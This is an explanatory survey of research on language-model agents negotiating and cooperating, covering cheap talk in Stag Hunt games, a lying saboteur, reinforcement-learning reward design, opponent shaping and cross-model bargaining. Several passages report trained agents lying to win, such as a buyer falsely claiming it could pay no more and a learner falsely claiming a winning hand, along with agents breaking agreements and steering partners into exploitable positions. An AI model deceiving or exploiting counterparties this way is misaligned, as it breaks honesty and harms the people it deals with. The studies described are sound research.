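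It's hard to tell from these transcripts whether an agent broke its word because it forgot or because it was greedy. The prompt even included an example of private reasoning in which an agent decides to bluff. *CooperBench* (2026) suggests that greed isn't the whole explanation. In this benchmark, two coding agents each add a feature to the same software, so neither has much to gain from breaking its word. They still deviated from their commitments, even when they communicated effectively. Pairs based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that did both jobs.

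### What more information cures

Yao and colleagues ran their full-disclosure test, in which both agents see all the projects from the start, in 120 games between GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. Efficiency rose from 79.6% to 85.3%, and collisions fell from 12.3% of rounds to 8.1%, but the agents found the best joint plan no more often (50.0% of rounds, compared with 52.9% before).

| Problem | Projects private | Projects disclosed |
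|---|---|---|
| Conflicting beliefs about the situation | 37.5% | 1.0% |
| Equal splits that miss the best plan | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Dropped agreements | 14.8% | 13.8% |
| Repeating a plan that could be better | 23.1% | 46.7% |

The last row gives the share of improvable rounds, and the other rows give the share of all rounds. Information nearly eliminated misunderstandings and wasteful equal splits, but it had almost no effect on dropped agreements, and agents with information stuck to flawed plans twice as often. Information also did not replace a shared history. Under strong conflict, keeping the same partner raised efficiency by 8.1 points when projects were private and by 15.5 points when they were disclosed.

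Under strong conflict, pairs that stayed together and knew each other's projects reached an efficiency of 89.0%, although they found the best joint plan in only 23.8% of rounds. This looks less like confusion than like many pairs settling for a safe plan a little below the best one, which may also have been fairer. Yao and colleagues conclude that the interaction itself is the bottleneck, and the evidence on dropped agreements supports them. But part of the shortfall in best joint plans may come from agents pursuing the goal they were given.

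The experiment covers only three models, all well behind the current best, and the disclosure test covers only one pair. Newer agents may well forget less. The kinds of failure seen here are more likely to carry over to them than the rates at which they occurred.

### One word among four agents

A much narrower channel can be enough when agents mainly need to coordinate. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) used a four-player Stag Hunt in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*. If all four players hunt the stag, each gets 10 points. If anyone hunts a hare, the hare hunters get 3 points each and the stag hunters get nothing. Hunting the stag is therefore worthwhile only if a player thinks there is more than a 30% chance that all three others will do the same. If the others decide independently, each has to be at least 67% likely to hunt the stag.

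In groups of four different language models, cooperation rose from 0% without communication to a reported 48.3% when each model could first broadcast a single word. The true figure is probably twice as high, since *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), which shares an author with the first paper, gives the result as 96.7%. The first paper's table seems to have halved the rates for groups that could talk. It also shows 50% for groups made up of two pairs from the same model family, while the text reports 100% and the average payoff was the maximum.

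The agents quickly settled on the word "stag", which made up 73% of messages in cooperative rounds. Words such as "together" worked less well, apparently because they didn't name an action.

The stag hunt is the easiest kind of problem for cheap talk, because an agent that expects others to believe "stag" also wants to hunt the stag. Madmoun and Lahlou report that talk raised cooperation from 0% to 100% for three OpenAI models in a game where four players pay into a common pot. But the experimenters multiplied the pot by four before dividing it equally, so each player got back every token they paid in and lost nothing by cooperating. Neither result shows that one word would help agents who disagree about how to divide a surplus.

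### When one speaker can't be trusted

El Mir and colleagues replaced one of the four players with a script that always says "stag" but hunts the hare. They ran 20 games of five rounds for each condition. Without the script, all four players hunted the stag in 77% of rounds. The script made unanimous cooperation impossible, so the informative result is how the other three players reacted.

In the first round, the models chose to hunt the stag 98% of the time. This fell to 43% in the second round and stayed between 27% and 43% after that. Since the saboteur never changed its behavior, continuing to hunt the stag was a mistake that was certain to earn nothing. Models from the Mixtral and DeepSeek families usually switched to hares for good and averaged 2.42 points a round, while Qwen and Llama models mostly kept hunting the stag and averaged 0.45. In one game, after four rounds of betrayal,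 Qwen reasoned that the saboteur's friendly messages might be a sign of growing trust.

The saboteur didn't profit from its lie, since it got 3 points a round whether or not anyone believed it and would have got 10 by telling the truth and hunting the stag. The experiment is therefore a better model of a faulty or malicious agent than of a selfish one, which would have more to gain from lying about its reservation price. The rules also contributed to the group's failure, because the other three could not exclude the saboteur or hunt without it.

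When the agents were arranged in a ring, each saw only its two neighbors' messages. All four hunted the stag in every round if the prompt didn't mention this limit, but in only 5% of rounds if it did. El Mir and colleagues infer that the agents became suspicious of players whose messages they couldn't see.

However, the prompt's wording is at least partly responsible. The version that disclosed the limit also included an instruction to consider what unseen players might have said and a question about whether it was safe to cooperate. Even when everyone could see every word, groups with this kind of prompt cooperated unanimously in 70% of rounds, versus 100% for groups with the plainer one. A designer who has to disclose such a limit should probably avoid hinting that it is dangerous.

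### Steady behavior is not cooperation

Messages can also make agents more consistent from one round to the next. Lorè and colleagues tested this with 19,200 pairs of agents. Each pair consisted of two copies of one of four small models and played ten rounds of one of four games. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma; a two-player Stag Hunt; Snowdrift, where defecting is the best response to a cooperator but mutual defection is the worst result; and Harmony, where cooperating is always better. In half of the pairs, each agent sent one sentence before both acted. The prompts presented each game in six ways, such as a business decision or a social situation.

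Agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. An agent that cooperates at random with probability *p* changes its action with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 50%, so many of the agents without messages must have been alternating systematically.

Messages made agents significantly steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and framing, and less steady in five. All five had social or team framings. Falcon was less steady in the social versions of Snowdrift and Harmony, and Gemma was less steady in the social versions of Stag Hunt and Harmony and the team version of Stag Hunt.

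Qwen and Granite, two of the four models, account for most of the average effect. Without messages, they switched more than 90% of the time, and messages reduced this by 83 and 74 percentage points, respectively. For Gemma and Falcon together, switching fell only from about 34% to 23%.

Steadiness can raise or lower agents' payoffs, depending on which action they repeat. An agent that always defects is as steady as one that always cooperates. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs given earlier, two agents that alternate in step average 2 points each per round, and two that alternate out of step average 2.5. They would average 3 if both always cooperated and 1 if both always defected. Lorè and colleagues therefore also checked which action the agents settled on.

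| Game | Mutual cooperation, silent | Mutual cooperation, messages | Points per round, silent | Points per round, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 42.2% | 72.3% | 2.34 | 2.74 |
| Snowdrift | 48.3% | 75.3% | 2.25 | 2.81 |
| Stag Hunt | 55.9% | 82.5% | 3.38 | 4.37 |
| Harmony | 57.5% | 83.4% | 3.40 | 4.43 |

On average, the agents settled on cooperation, and each earned between 0.40 and 1.04 more points per round. But the largest gain came in Harmony, where the agents' interests don't conflict. Copies of Qwen went from 2.37 to 4.68 points there. Qwen had been alternating between a good action and a bad one, so its messages mainly corrected this habit rather than resolving a conflict. Falcon, which didn't alternate, gained almost nothing in Stag Hunt and Harmony and 0.12 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

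Larger models also differ in how they respond to conversation. In experiments by Buscemi and colleagues, conversing in English partly preserved cooperation among GPT-4o agents in the last of ten rounds, but it disrupted cooperation among DeepSeek-V3 agents, which cooperated by default and continued to do so when they exchanged numbers.

Too much persistence can also entrench defection. Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, simulated a network of simple programmed players who could signal an intention to cooperate and copied successful neighbors. Cooperation was highest when players picked a random strategy in about one of every 1,000 updates. These random choices broke up groups of defectors that would otherwise have lasted. The players weren't language models, but occasional random choices might also help a pair of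 language models stuck in a poor plan.

### Remedies

Researchers have tested few remedies for these failures, and mostly on a small scale. Yao and colleagues tested two prompt changes, each in 20 games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 under strong conflict. Telling agents to begin each round by sharing their projects reduced collisions from 28.7% of rounds to 17.5% and raised the share of rounds with the best joint plan from 20.7% to 28.8%. Telling them to reason about the other side's goals lowered that share from 20.7% to 16.3%. The researchers say the second prompt backfired, but the drop is about four rounds out of 80 and could easily be chance.

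An instruction to ask questions before proposing anything might prevent premature agreement. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) found similar problems when pairs of agents solved spatial and logic puzzles. The agents left questions unasked, committed themselves before combining what each knew, and confirmed their own proposals instead of letting their partner check them. Agents also need to keep talking after a mediocre result. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examined 3,211 failed runs of multi-agent systems and attributed failure less to the first mistake than to agents' inability to repair it. That sample contains no successful runs, so it can't show how often agents recover.

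The natural remedy for agents losing the history of earlier rounds is a short record of what each partner wanted and what the two agreed, which an agent can reread in the next round. Yao and colleagues suggest this but didn't try it. The record has to preserve the agreement as well as facts about the partner. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examines whether shared understanding survives when an agent compresses a conversation into memory.

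Preventing dropped agreements probably requires a change in the protocol. Software could hold both orders until each agent has seen the other's, and reject any pair whose total exceeds the stock. This would have prevented both of the collisions described above. *GenCoord* (2026) goes further, turning the commitments of agents in a simulated world into executable steps and then checking whether the agents fulfilled them. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), agents write contracts that all of them can inspect and sign.

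As a simpler first test, experimenters could repeat the agreed quantities to each agent just before it orders and change nothing else. If most broken agreements disappeared, forgetting would be the main cause and a reminder would be enough. Otherwise, the agents would be breaking agreements despite being reminded of the terms, and the protocol would have to make that unprofitable.

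## Training agents to negotiate by reinforcement learning

Unlike a reminder or a new rule, reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so an agent negotiates differently under the same protocol. What the agent learns depends on what it is rewarded for and who it practices against.

### Assigning credit to a message

An agent makes dozens of choices in a negotiation but receives only one payoff, at the end. Suppose a seller in the $40/$80 game praises the item, mentions the weather, asks for $70 and sells at $65. If the seller's payoff is above average, the REINFORCE rule described earlier makes all of these choices more likely, including the remark about the weather. The effect on useless remarks averages out only over many games, because they precede bad deals as often as good ones.

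One response is to give later choices more credit. In the experiment by Lewis and colleagues, the word at position *t* in a dialogue of length *T* received a credit of

γ<sup>*T*−*t*</sup>(*r* − μ),

where *r* is the agent's score, μ is a running average of past scores, and γ is 0.95. The human dialogues in their dataset averaged about 50 words. In a dialogue of that length, the first word would get only about 8% as much credit as the last, even if it began a very useful question.

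Newer experiments mostly use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same negotiation. Bergemann and colleagues had their agent negotiate eight times over the same item with the same reservation prices. They subtracted the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. If seven attempts earn 0.4 and one earns 0.8, the higher-earning attempt gets a weight of about 2.6 and the others about −0.4. This removes the luck of drawing an easy pair of prices, but every word within an attempt still gets the same weight.

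If both agents learn, each must also adapt to a partner whose behavior keeps changing. A seller may discover that the buyer gives in after three refusals, and so learn to refuse three times, while the buyer learns to hold out for a fourth. Each has then adapted to the other's earlier behavior. Researchers often avoid this by freezing one agent (stopping its learning), but the other may then learn a strategy that works only against that partner.

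### Learning from human dialogues

Lewis and colleagues trained agents to divide books, hats and balls by negotiating in English, with each side valuing the whole pool at 10 points. They first trained a neural network to imitate people, which made it fluent but too willing to compromise. They then trained one copy by reinforcement learning in 4,086 simulated conversations with a frozen copy. When they updated both copies, the messages diverged from human language. This language drift happens because a reward based on points does not penalize odd wording that the partner has learned to accept. Even with a frozen partner, they followed every four reinforcement updates with one update on human dialogues.

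Some agents also planned before each turn. They drafted ten possible messages, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the message with the best average result. In the table, failed negotiations count as zero points.

| Agent | Score against frozen imitator | Score against people | People's score | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
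| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the agent's score by 1.7 points against the frozen imitator but lowered it by 0.4 against people. The agent that combined both methods outscored its human partners but earned no more against them than the imitator did. The deals it reached were better, in that neither side could have gained without the other losing in 82% of them, compared with 66% for the imitator. But it often rephrased the same demand, and many people preferred getting nothing to giving in.

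*Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) tried to prevent language drift by letting the agent learn only what kind of move to make. The agent's parser reduces the other side's message to a dialogue act, so "How about 150?" becomes propose(150). A manager chooses the next act, such as counter(245). A generator then finds a sentence that a person wrote in a similar situation and fills in the price. Reinforcement learning changes only the manager, which chooses from fewer than ten kinds of act.

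The researchers collected 6,682 human dialogues about items for sale on Craigslist, and hired people to chat with the trained agents. An agent trained to maximize profit by choosing individual words used the same three sentences for 81.6% of its messages. People rated how human it seemed at 1.7 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for the agent trained to choose dialogue acts and 4.3 for other people.

The separation helped with the wording but not with the strategy. After training for profit, the act-based agent averaged its full target price in the deals it made, but it made a deal in only 22% of chats, down from 84% before training. Its reward was 1 for a deal at its target price, 0 for one at the midpoint between the two sides' targets, and −1 for no deal. Its average reward with people fell from about −0.11 before reinforcement learning to 0.22 − 0.78 = −0.56 afterward.

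He et al. blame the practice partner, a frozen imitation model that usually agreed after a few turns of insistence, whereas people got annoyed. The agent did better with a hand-written rule that split the difference in every counteroffer, reaching deals in 75% of chats with an average score of about −0.08.

### Learning during the game

Agents can also learn from the partner they are facing, which requires learning within a few rounds rather than thousands of games. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperating with Machines*, built such an agent for repeated games, called S#. It works as follows:

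1. From a description of the game, S# computes a set of "experts", each of which is a strategy or a simple learning rule.
2. It estimates the most each expert could earn and discards those that fall short of its aspiration level, the average payoff it currently thinks achievable.
3. Among the rest, it looks for experts whose plans fit the partner's latest proposal. If none fits, it ignores the proposal.
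4. It follows one of these experts for several rounds and sends messages that match the expert's plan, chosen from a list of 19 speech acts.
5. It adjusts its aspiration level according to what it earned, and then chooses again.

The messages can't drift because S# never learns their wording. S# also usually does what it says, since its messages come from the strategy it is about to follow.

In the last of three studies, 66 volunteers played the Prisoner's Dilemma and two other repeated games without knowing whether their partner was a person. Being able to send messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Pairs of S# agents cooperated more than pairs of people did. People were more likely than S# to abandon cooperation that was working, which nearly always lost them points, and a sizable share broke promises. S# used more threats and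 less praise than people did, so friendliness doesn't explain its success.

People could send only the same 19 messages, so the study doesn't show how well S# would work with free text. S# also needs the game's payoffs in advance, which a bargainer with a private reservation price doesn't reveal.

### What the reward counts

The most common reward is the agent's own payoff, and small details of its design matter. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer based on Qwen3-30B, an open-weight language model. For a buyer with value *v*, a seller with cost *c* and a price *p*, the reward for a deal was

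(*v* − *p*) / |*v* − *c*|,

with a floor of −1. In the $40/$80 game, a price of $50 earns 0.75. No deal earns 0, so walking away beats any deal at a loss, and offering more than the item is worth to the buyer ends the negotiation with a reward of −1. The untrained model made such offers in 10% of negotiations, and the trained one in 0.1%.

Bergemann and colleagues' reward gave zero for surplus both to an agent that rightly walked away and to one that accepted a loss. They first trained Qwen3 models to imitate negotiations between copies of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, then trained them by reinforcement learning (GRPO) against a frozen GPT-4.1. Imitation roughly doubled the share of the surplus that the models captured, but they usually closed fewer deals. When there was a surplus, the larger model's deal rate as a seller fell from 97.3% to 49.3%. Reinforcement learning raised it to 99.0%,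 but the seller's share fell back to 40.2%, almost exactly where it had started. When there was no surplus, the smaller model sold at a loss in 4% of negotiations before training, 0.5% after imitation, and 4% again after reinforcement learning. Bergemann and colleagues propose an explicit penalty for deals made at a loss, as in Liu and colleagues' reward.

A seller that learns to earn more may be creating value or taking it from the buyer. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained sellers based on Google's Gemma 4 models to negotiate contracts with seven to ten terms. For the two larger models, the buyer's loss equaled 88% and 93% of the seller's gain, and joint gain didn't measurably change. Tripling the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model, cut these figures to 55% and 48%, and joint gain rose. An agent trained on its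 own payoff can therefore also increase joint gain, at least when there are several terms to trade. But each model was trained only once at each rate, so the difference between rates might partly be luck.

Rewarding an agent for the joint payoff makes cooperation easy to learn, as Cao and colleagues' prosocial agents showed, but leaves the agent vulnerable. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a repeated game called Trust-and-Split. In each round, two agents privately draw rock, paper or scissors, then divide ten coins. Each coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each agent sends a message, and then both claim a number of coins at the same time. If the claims total more than ten, software scales them down in proportion. The hands and claims then become public.

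The two agents split ten coins, each worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. If both claim all the coins, they get five each and average 27.5 points. If the agent with the winning hand takes everything, the average is 50. Copies of Qwen 2.5 7B trained on their own payoffs ended up at 27.5. They truthfully told each other their hands but still claimed all the coins, so a lack of information was not the problem. Agents trained on the joint payoff averaged 49.9 with each other, but only 17.5 against agents trained on their own payoffs, who averaged 50.6.

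In this game, an agent trained on a mixture of the two rewards would need to give its partner's points only a little weight. Giving up a coin with the losing hand loses the agent 1 point and earns its partner 10, so the agent should give up the coin if that weight is above 0.1. But it still has to believe its partner's claim about who won, and a greedy partner could claim the winning hand every time.

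Rewarding an agent for fairness can also make outcomes less fair. When He and colleagues trained an agent to minimize the difference between the two sides' payoffs, the average difference in its price negotiations with people rose from 0.12 to 0.56. The buyer's target was hidden, so the agent had to guess what price would be fair, and practicing against a model seems to have prepared it badly for bargaining with people.

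### Who the practice partner is

Liu and colleagues trained their buyer against a frozen copy of the same model, which made the buyer's progress easy to measure. The copy could not sell below its cost. Before training, the buyer opened with offers close to its limit. It soon learned to open much lower, and between the 12th and 20th training steps its opening offers were so low that negotiations often ended in deadlock. It then raised its opening offers and reached deals more often. Later it lowered its opening offers again and still reached deals about 90% of the time.

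Liu and colleagues attribute this last phase to persuasion. Their evidence is that the conversations got longer while the deal rate stayed high, but patient haggling over numbers could produce the same pattern. In one example, a buyer willing to pay $56 opened at $10 and bought at $30 after falsely saying it could go no higher.

The buyer's toughness did not reduce how often it reached a deal with the kind of seller it had trained with. It agreed in 92.0% of these negotiations, compared with 91.8% for a GPT-5.4 buyer, and earned nearly twice the reward. Against a GPT-5.4 seller, which it had not trained with, it agreed in 75.0%, compared with 91.4% for the GPT-5.4 buyer. It still earned more, averaging 41% of the available surplus compared with the GPT-5.4 buyer's 18%. But the seller's average share fell from about 73% to 34%, so together the two captured 16 percentage points less of the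 surplus.

Tabacof and Joglekar trained sellers against two frozen GPT buyers, then tested them in 1,152 negotiations with two new buyers, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. On a scale where 1 is the seller's best contract and −0.3 is no deal, training at the lower learning rate raised scores by 0.001 for the smallest model and 0.078 for the largest. The higher rate helped the smaller models most. A 12-billion-parameter seller scored 0.53 without training and 0.60 with it, compared with 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 5 as a seller.

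The larger trained sellers also learned to name terms in their first message. The 12-billion-parameter model did this in 2% of negotiations before training and in 77% after training at the higher rate. Such an opening may anchor the negotiation, but the experiment can't show that it caused the gains. The 4.5-billion-parameter model gained the most but used this opening in only 21% of negotiations.

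In self-play, the partner improves along with the agent, but both may settle into bad habits. Piche and colleagues used self-play to train models from several families, rewarding each for its own payoff, and all of them became greedy in all three games tested. Miceli-Barone and colleagues report that training a buyer and a seller together reduced their total gain, and that training for profit made agents less honest.

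A population of partners offers more variety. Piche and colleagues stored earlier versions of their agent and sometimes used one as the opponent. In a game where agents split hats, books and balls without sending messages, their full method, described in the next part, averaged 111 points with stored opponents and 83 without them. However, earlier versions of one agent are still similar to each other, so practicing against them prepares an agent less well for unfamiliar partners than practicing against separately trained models would.

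### Accounting for the other agent's learning

The methods so far treat the partner as part of the scenery. Opponent shaping instead takes into account that the partner is learning too, and that an agent's behavior affects what it learns. Foerster and colleagues introduced the idea in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), known as LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two agents' policy parameters and *V*₁ and *V*₂ their expected payoffs. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ to increase *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent increases

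*V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∇<sub>θ₂</sub>*V*₂(θ₁, θ₂).

Here Δθ₂ is the step an ordinary learner in the partner's place would take next, and η is the size of that step. Because the step depends on θ₁, the agent can change its own behavior to change what its partner learns.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why this favors reciprocity. Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability *p* if its partner cooperated in the last round and with probability *q* if it defected, and the partner's moves don't depend on history. With the payoffs given earlier, the partner loses at most 2 points now by cooperating once. Doing so also raises the probability that agent 1 cooperates in the next round by *p* − *q*, which gains the partner at least 3(*p* − *q*) points on average in that round. If a point in the next round is worth δ points now, a partner that cares only about its own payoff will learn to cooperate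 whenever 3δ(*p* − *q*) > 2. An agent that always cooperates has *p* = *q*, so it gives its partner no reason to cooperate. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) recounts that LOLA agents did learn something close to tit-for-tat, cooperating after cooperation and defecting after defection.

LOLA assumes that its partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. Each then expects the other to adapt and doesn't adapt itself, which *COLA* (2022) describes as "arrogant" behavior. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces LOLA's failures to the same behavior and modifies the update to make it more stable. LOLA is also impractical for language models because the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters.

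*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reduces the idea to a small change in ordinary reinforcement learning. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than the agent's average result in that situation. Ordinary training weights agent 1's action at time *t* by its own advantage, *A*₁(*t*). Advantage Alignment uses the weight

*A*₁(*t*) + βγ *A*₂(*t*) Σ<sub>*k*<*t*</sub> γ<sup>*t*−*k*</sup>*A*₁(*k*),

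where *A*₂ is the partner's advantage, γ discounts over time and β sets the strength of the new term. The sum measures how well agent 1 has done recently.

Suppose a generous move has an advantage of −2 for agent 1 and 3 for its partner. Ordinary training gives the move a weight of −2, which makes it less likely. Let β = 0.5 and γ = 1. If agent 1's earlier advantages add up to 4, the weight is −2 + 0.5 × 3 × 4 = 4, so the move becomes more likely. If they add up to −4, the weight is −8, so the move becomes less likely. The agent therefore learns to be generous only when earlier play has gone well for it.

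Piche and colleagues applied this to Qwen 2.5 7B. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents averaged 2.96 points per round with the new term, close to the payoff for mutual cooperation, and 1.0 without it, close to the payoff for mutual defection. The table shows Trust-and-Split, where the highest possible total is 100.

| Partner of the Advantage Alignment agent | Its points | Partner's points | Total |
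|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 41.6 | 41.6 | 83.2 |
| An agent trained on joint payoff | 44.9 | 37.1 | 82.0 |
| An agent trained on its own payoff | 26.2 | 30.0 | 56.2 |

The agent cooperated with cooperative partners and lost little to greedy ones. It also took somewhat more than its share from agents trained to maximize the joint payoff, so its cooperation was partly opportunistic.

As a harder test, Piche and colleagues froze one agent and trained another against it for profit, to see whether the new agent could learn to exploit it. When the frozen agent was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model running at low reasoning effort, the learner came to exploit it, partly by falsely claiming to have won with a losing hand. The best the learner could do against a frozen agent trained with Advantage Alignment was cooperate.

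The method isn't yet reliable. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with a different model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down into malformed output. Training also requires both agents' payoffs, though the finished agent doesn't need them. A developer has these payoffs in a simulation, but rival companies would be unlikely to share theirs.

Anticipating a partner's learning doesn't guarantee cooperation. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), language models influenced what their partners learned just by interacting with them. Piche and colleagues note that such agents can steer partners into positions where they can easily be exploited.

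### Checking a trained negotiator

A rising reward during training can hide several failures, each of which leaves its own trace:

- Language drift shows up in the transcripts. When Tabacof and Joglekar raised the learning rate tenfold for their smallest model, 92% of its messages contained stray fragments of the code for its formal offers, and 53% began with "I appreciate". Its average score still rose by 0.05. Counting repeated openings and stray code is a cheap test.
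- An agent that has learned to exploit a frozen partner does much better against that partner's relatives than against other models. The same small seller scored 0.175 higher against the GPT buyer than against the Claude buyer, while for other versions of this model the gap was between 0.03 and 0.08. The test needs partners from at least two model families, and people if the agent will deal with people.
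- A private convention produces high scores with the training partner and low scores with an equally capable stranger. To detect it, experimenters can pair agents from separate training runs. Piche and colleagues paired each Advantage Alignment agent only with itself or with differently trained agents, so it is unclear whether two such agents from separate runs would cooperate as well.
- Excessive toughness raises the agent's share of each deal while the number of deals falls. An agent whose share rises from 50% to 80% comes out ahead only if it keeps at least 62.5% of its former deals. Even then, every lost deal wastes a surplus that the two sides could have divided, so the deal rate and the partner's payoff belong next to the agent's own score.

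## How dialogue strategy and choice of model change outcomes

A market's operator can't retrain the agents other people bring. A protocol that works well with one model may work badly with another, or may work only when both sides use the same model.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Chen Liang and Fasheng Xu (2026) varied both the protocol and the model. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained over supply contracts in 9,840 negotiations. When copies of one model bargained with each other, removing free text changed the buyer's average share of the surplus by only 1.3 percentage points. With free text, that share ranged from 37.9% to 91.4% depending on the model.

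### A contract with hidden demand

The seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and the buyer resells it for $60. They negotiate a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high (80 units on average) or low (40 units).

The best quantity equals average demand, because ordering one unit too many or one too few costs the pair $30. With high demand and an order of 80 units, the buyer can expect to sell about 76, since demand sometimes falls short. Those sales bring in $4,561, which leaves a surplus of $2,161 after the $2,400 production cost. Both sides gain from any payment between $2,400 and $4,561.

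Liang and Xu took their benchmark from an equilibrium that Feng and colleagues derived in 2015. In that equilibrium, the seller accepts the buyer's first offer if the buyer opens. If the seller opens, a high-demand buyer accepts at once, and a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts. Agreement takes 1.25 turns on average.

In self-play, the models reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the best possible surplus, but they took 2.98 turns on average. The experiment discounted later deals as in Rubinstein's model, with a discount factor δ between 0.4 and 0.9. The agents therefore lost 21% to 34% of the best possible surplus to delay, depending on how patient the two sides were. Poor terms and failed deals brought the total loss to between 25% and 39%.

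In practice, few businesses would lose this much, because language models exchange offers in seconds. Liang and Xu treat the discounted figures as a stress test. Still, discounting changes the ranking. Qwen3-Max captured 98.7% of the surplus before discounting but only 50.8% after it, the lowest of the nine, because it averaged 3.75 turns.

The strongest model from each company took more turns than the weakest (3.25 compared with 2.75) but found more efficient contracts (98.9% efficiency compared with 91.0%). One side lost money in 19.2% of the weakest models' deals, 0.6% of the middle group's, and none of the strongest models'.

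Most of these losses came from two models that don't reason before answering, GPT-4o-mini (36.2% of its deals) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%). Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model in the same group, had a rate of 2.9%. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B were also the oldest models, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of age. In 79% of the losing deals, the buyer overestimated its revenue, an error that software could catch by recalculating the profit. Such a check is still worth having, because Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept losing deals in the price-bargaining game.

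### What happens without free text

Liang and Xu repeated the self-play test with numeric offers only.

| Model | Buyer's share, free text | Buyer's share, offers only | Efficiency, free text | Efficiency, offers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.8% | 64.1% | 84.6% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 51.3% | 94.0% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 40.5% | 98.2% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.3% | 41.7% | 98.7% | 97.1% |
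| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.4% | 45.9% | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.9% | 50.2% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.7% | 50.0% | 89.8% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.8% | 60.2% | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.4% | 91.0% | 98.7% | 97.9% |

Removing free text changed the buyer's share significantly for four models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini buyers did better without it, which suggests that these models use words more effectively as sellers than as buyers, while Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro buyers did worse. A ban on free text would therefore help buyers in some markets and sellers in others, depending on which models take part.

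Free text also helped weaker models find good contracts. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-32B each lost about 10 points of efficiency without it, while the strongest model from each company lost at most 1.2 points.

Liang and Xu group these results by company. With free text, the average buyer share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. Averaging the offers-only figures in the table gives 52%, 46% and 67%, which puts OpenAI above Google, largely because of GPT-4o-mini, although Liang and Xu report that the order stays the same without text. Results for Alibaba's individual models also ranged from 53% to 91%. When they doubled the retail price to $120, the average for OpenAI's models rose from 40% to 53%. A company's name is therefore a poor guide to how its next model will bargain, or how a current one will bargain in another market.

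### Patience as an instruction

The experimenters wrote the discount factors (δ) into both agents' prompts, and these values strongly affected how the agents split the surplus. When the buyer's δ was 0.4 and the seller's was 0.9, the buyer got 40.2% of the surplus, compared with about 13% in the benchmark. When the values were swapped, the buyer got 70.9%, compared with about 91% in the benchmark. The more patient agent got the larger share, as theory predicts, but the splits were much closer to equal than in the benchmark.

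Liang and Xu attribute 90% of the explained variation in shares to patience. However, the four factors in their calculation, which did not include the company or the individual model, explained only about 15% of the total variation, so patience accounts for about 14% of the total.

The patience stated in a prompt doesn't have to match the real cost of waiting, so a company can choose it. Liang and Xu compared patience values of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 to find the most profitable. When the true value was 0.9, all nine models earned the most on average as sellers if the prompt stated it truthfully, but five earned more as buyers if the prompt understated it. When the true value was 0.7, seven of the nine did best as sellers with a prompt that said 0.9.

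These gains are probably overstated, because the researchers chose the best setting after seeing the results. The prompts also presented each side's patience to the other as a fact. If each company could choose what number to report, it could claim to be patient when it wasn't, and the other side would have reason to ignore the claim.

Deleting discounting from the prompts altogether had a milder effect. Negotiations lengthened from 3.39 turns to 4.02, and efficiency hardly changed.

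### Different models on each side

In self-play, a model's skill as a buyer can hide its weakness as a seller. Liang and Xu therefore paired the strongest model from each company with the other two, in both roles. All 1,440 negotiations ended in a deal. The table shows the buyer's share, with the self-play results for comparison.

| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini 3 Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
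| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

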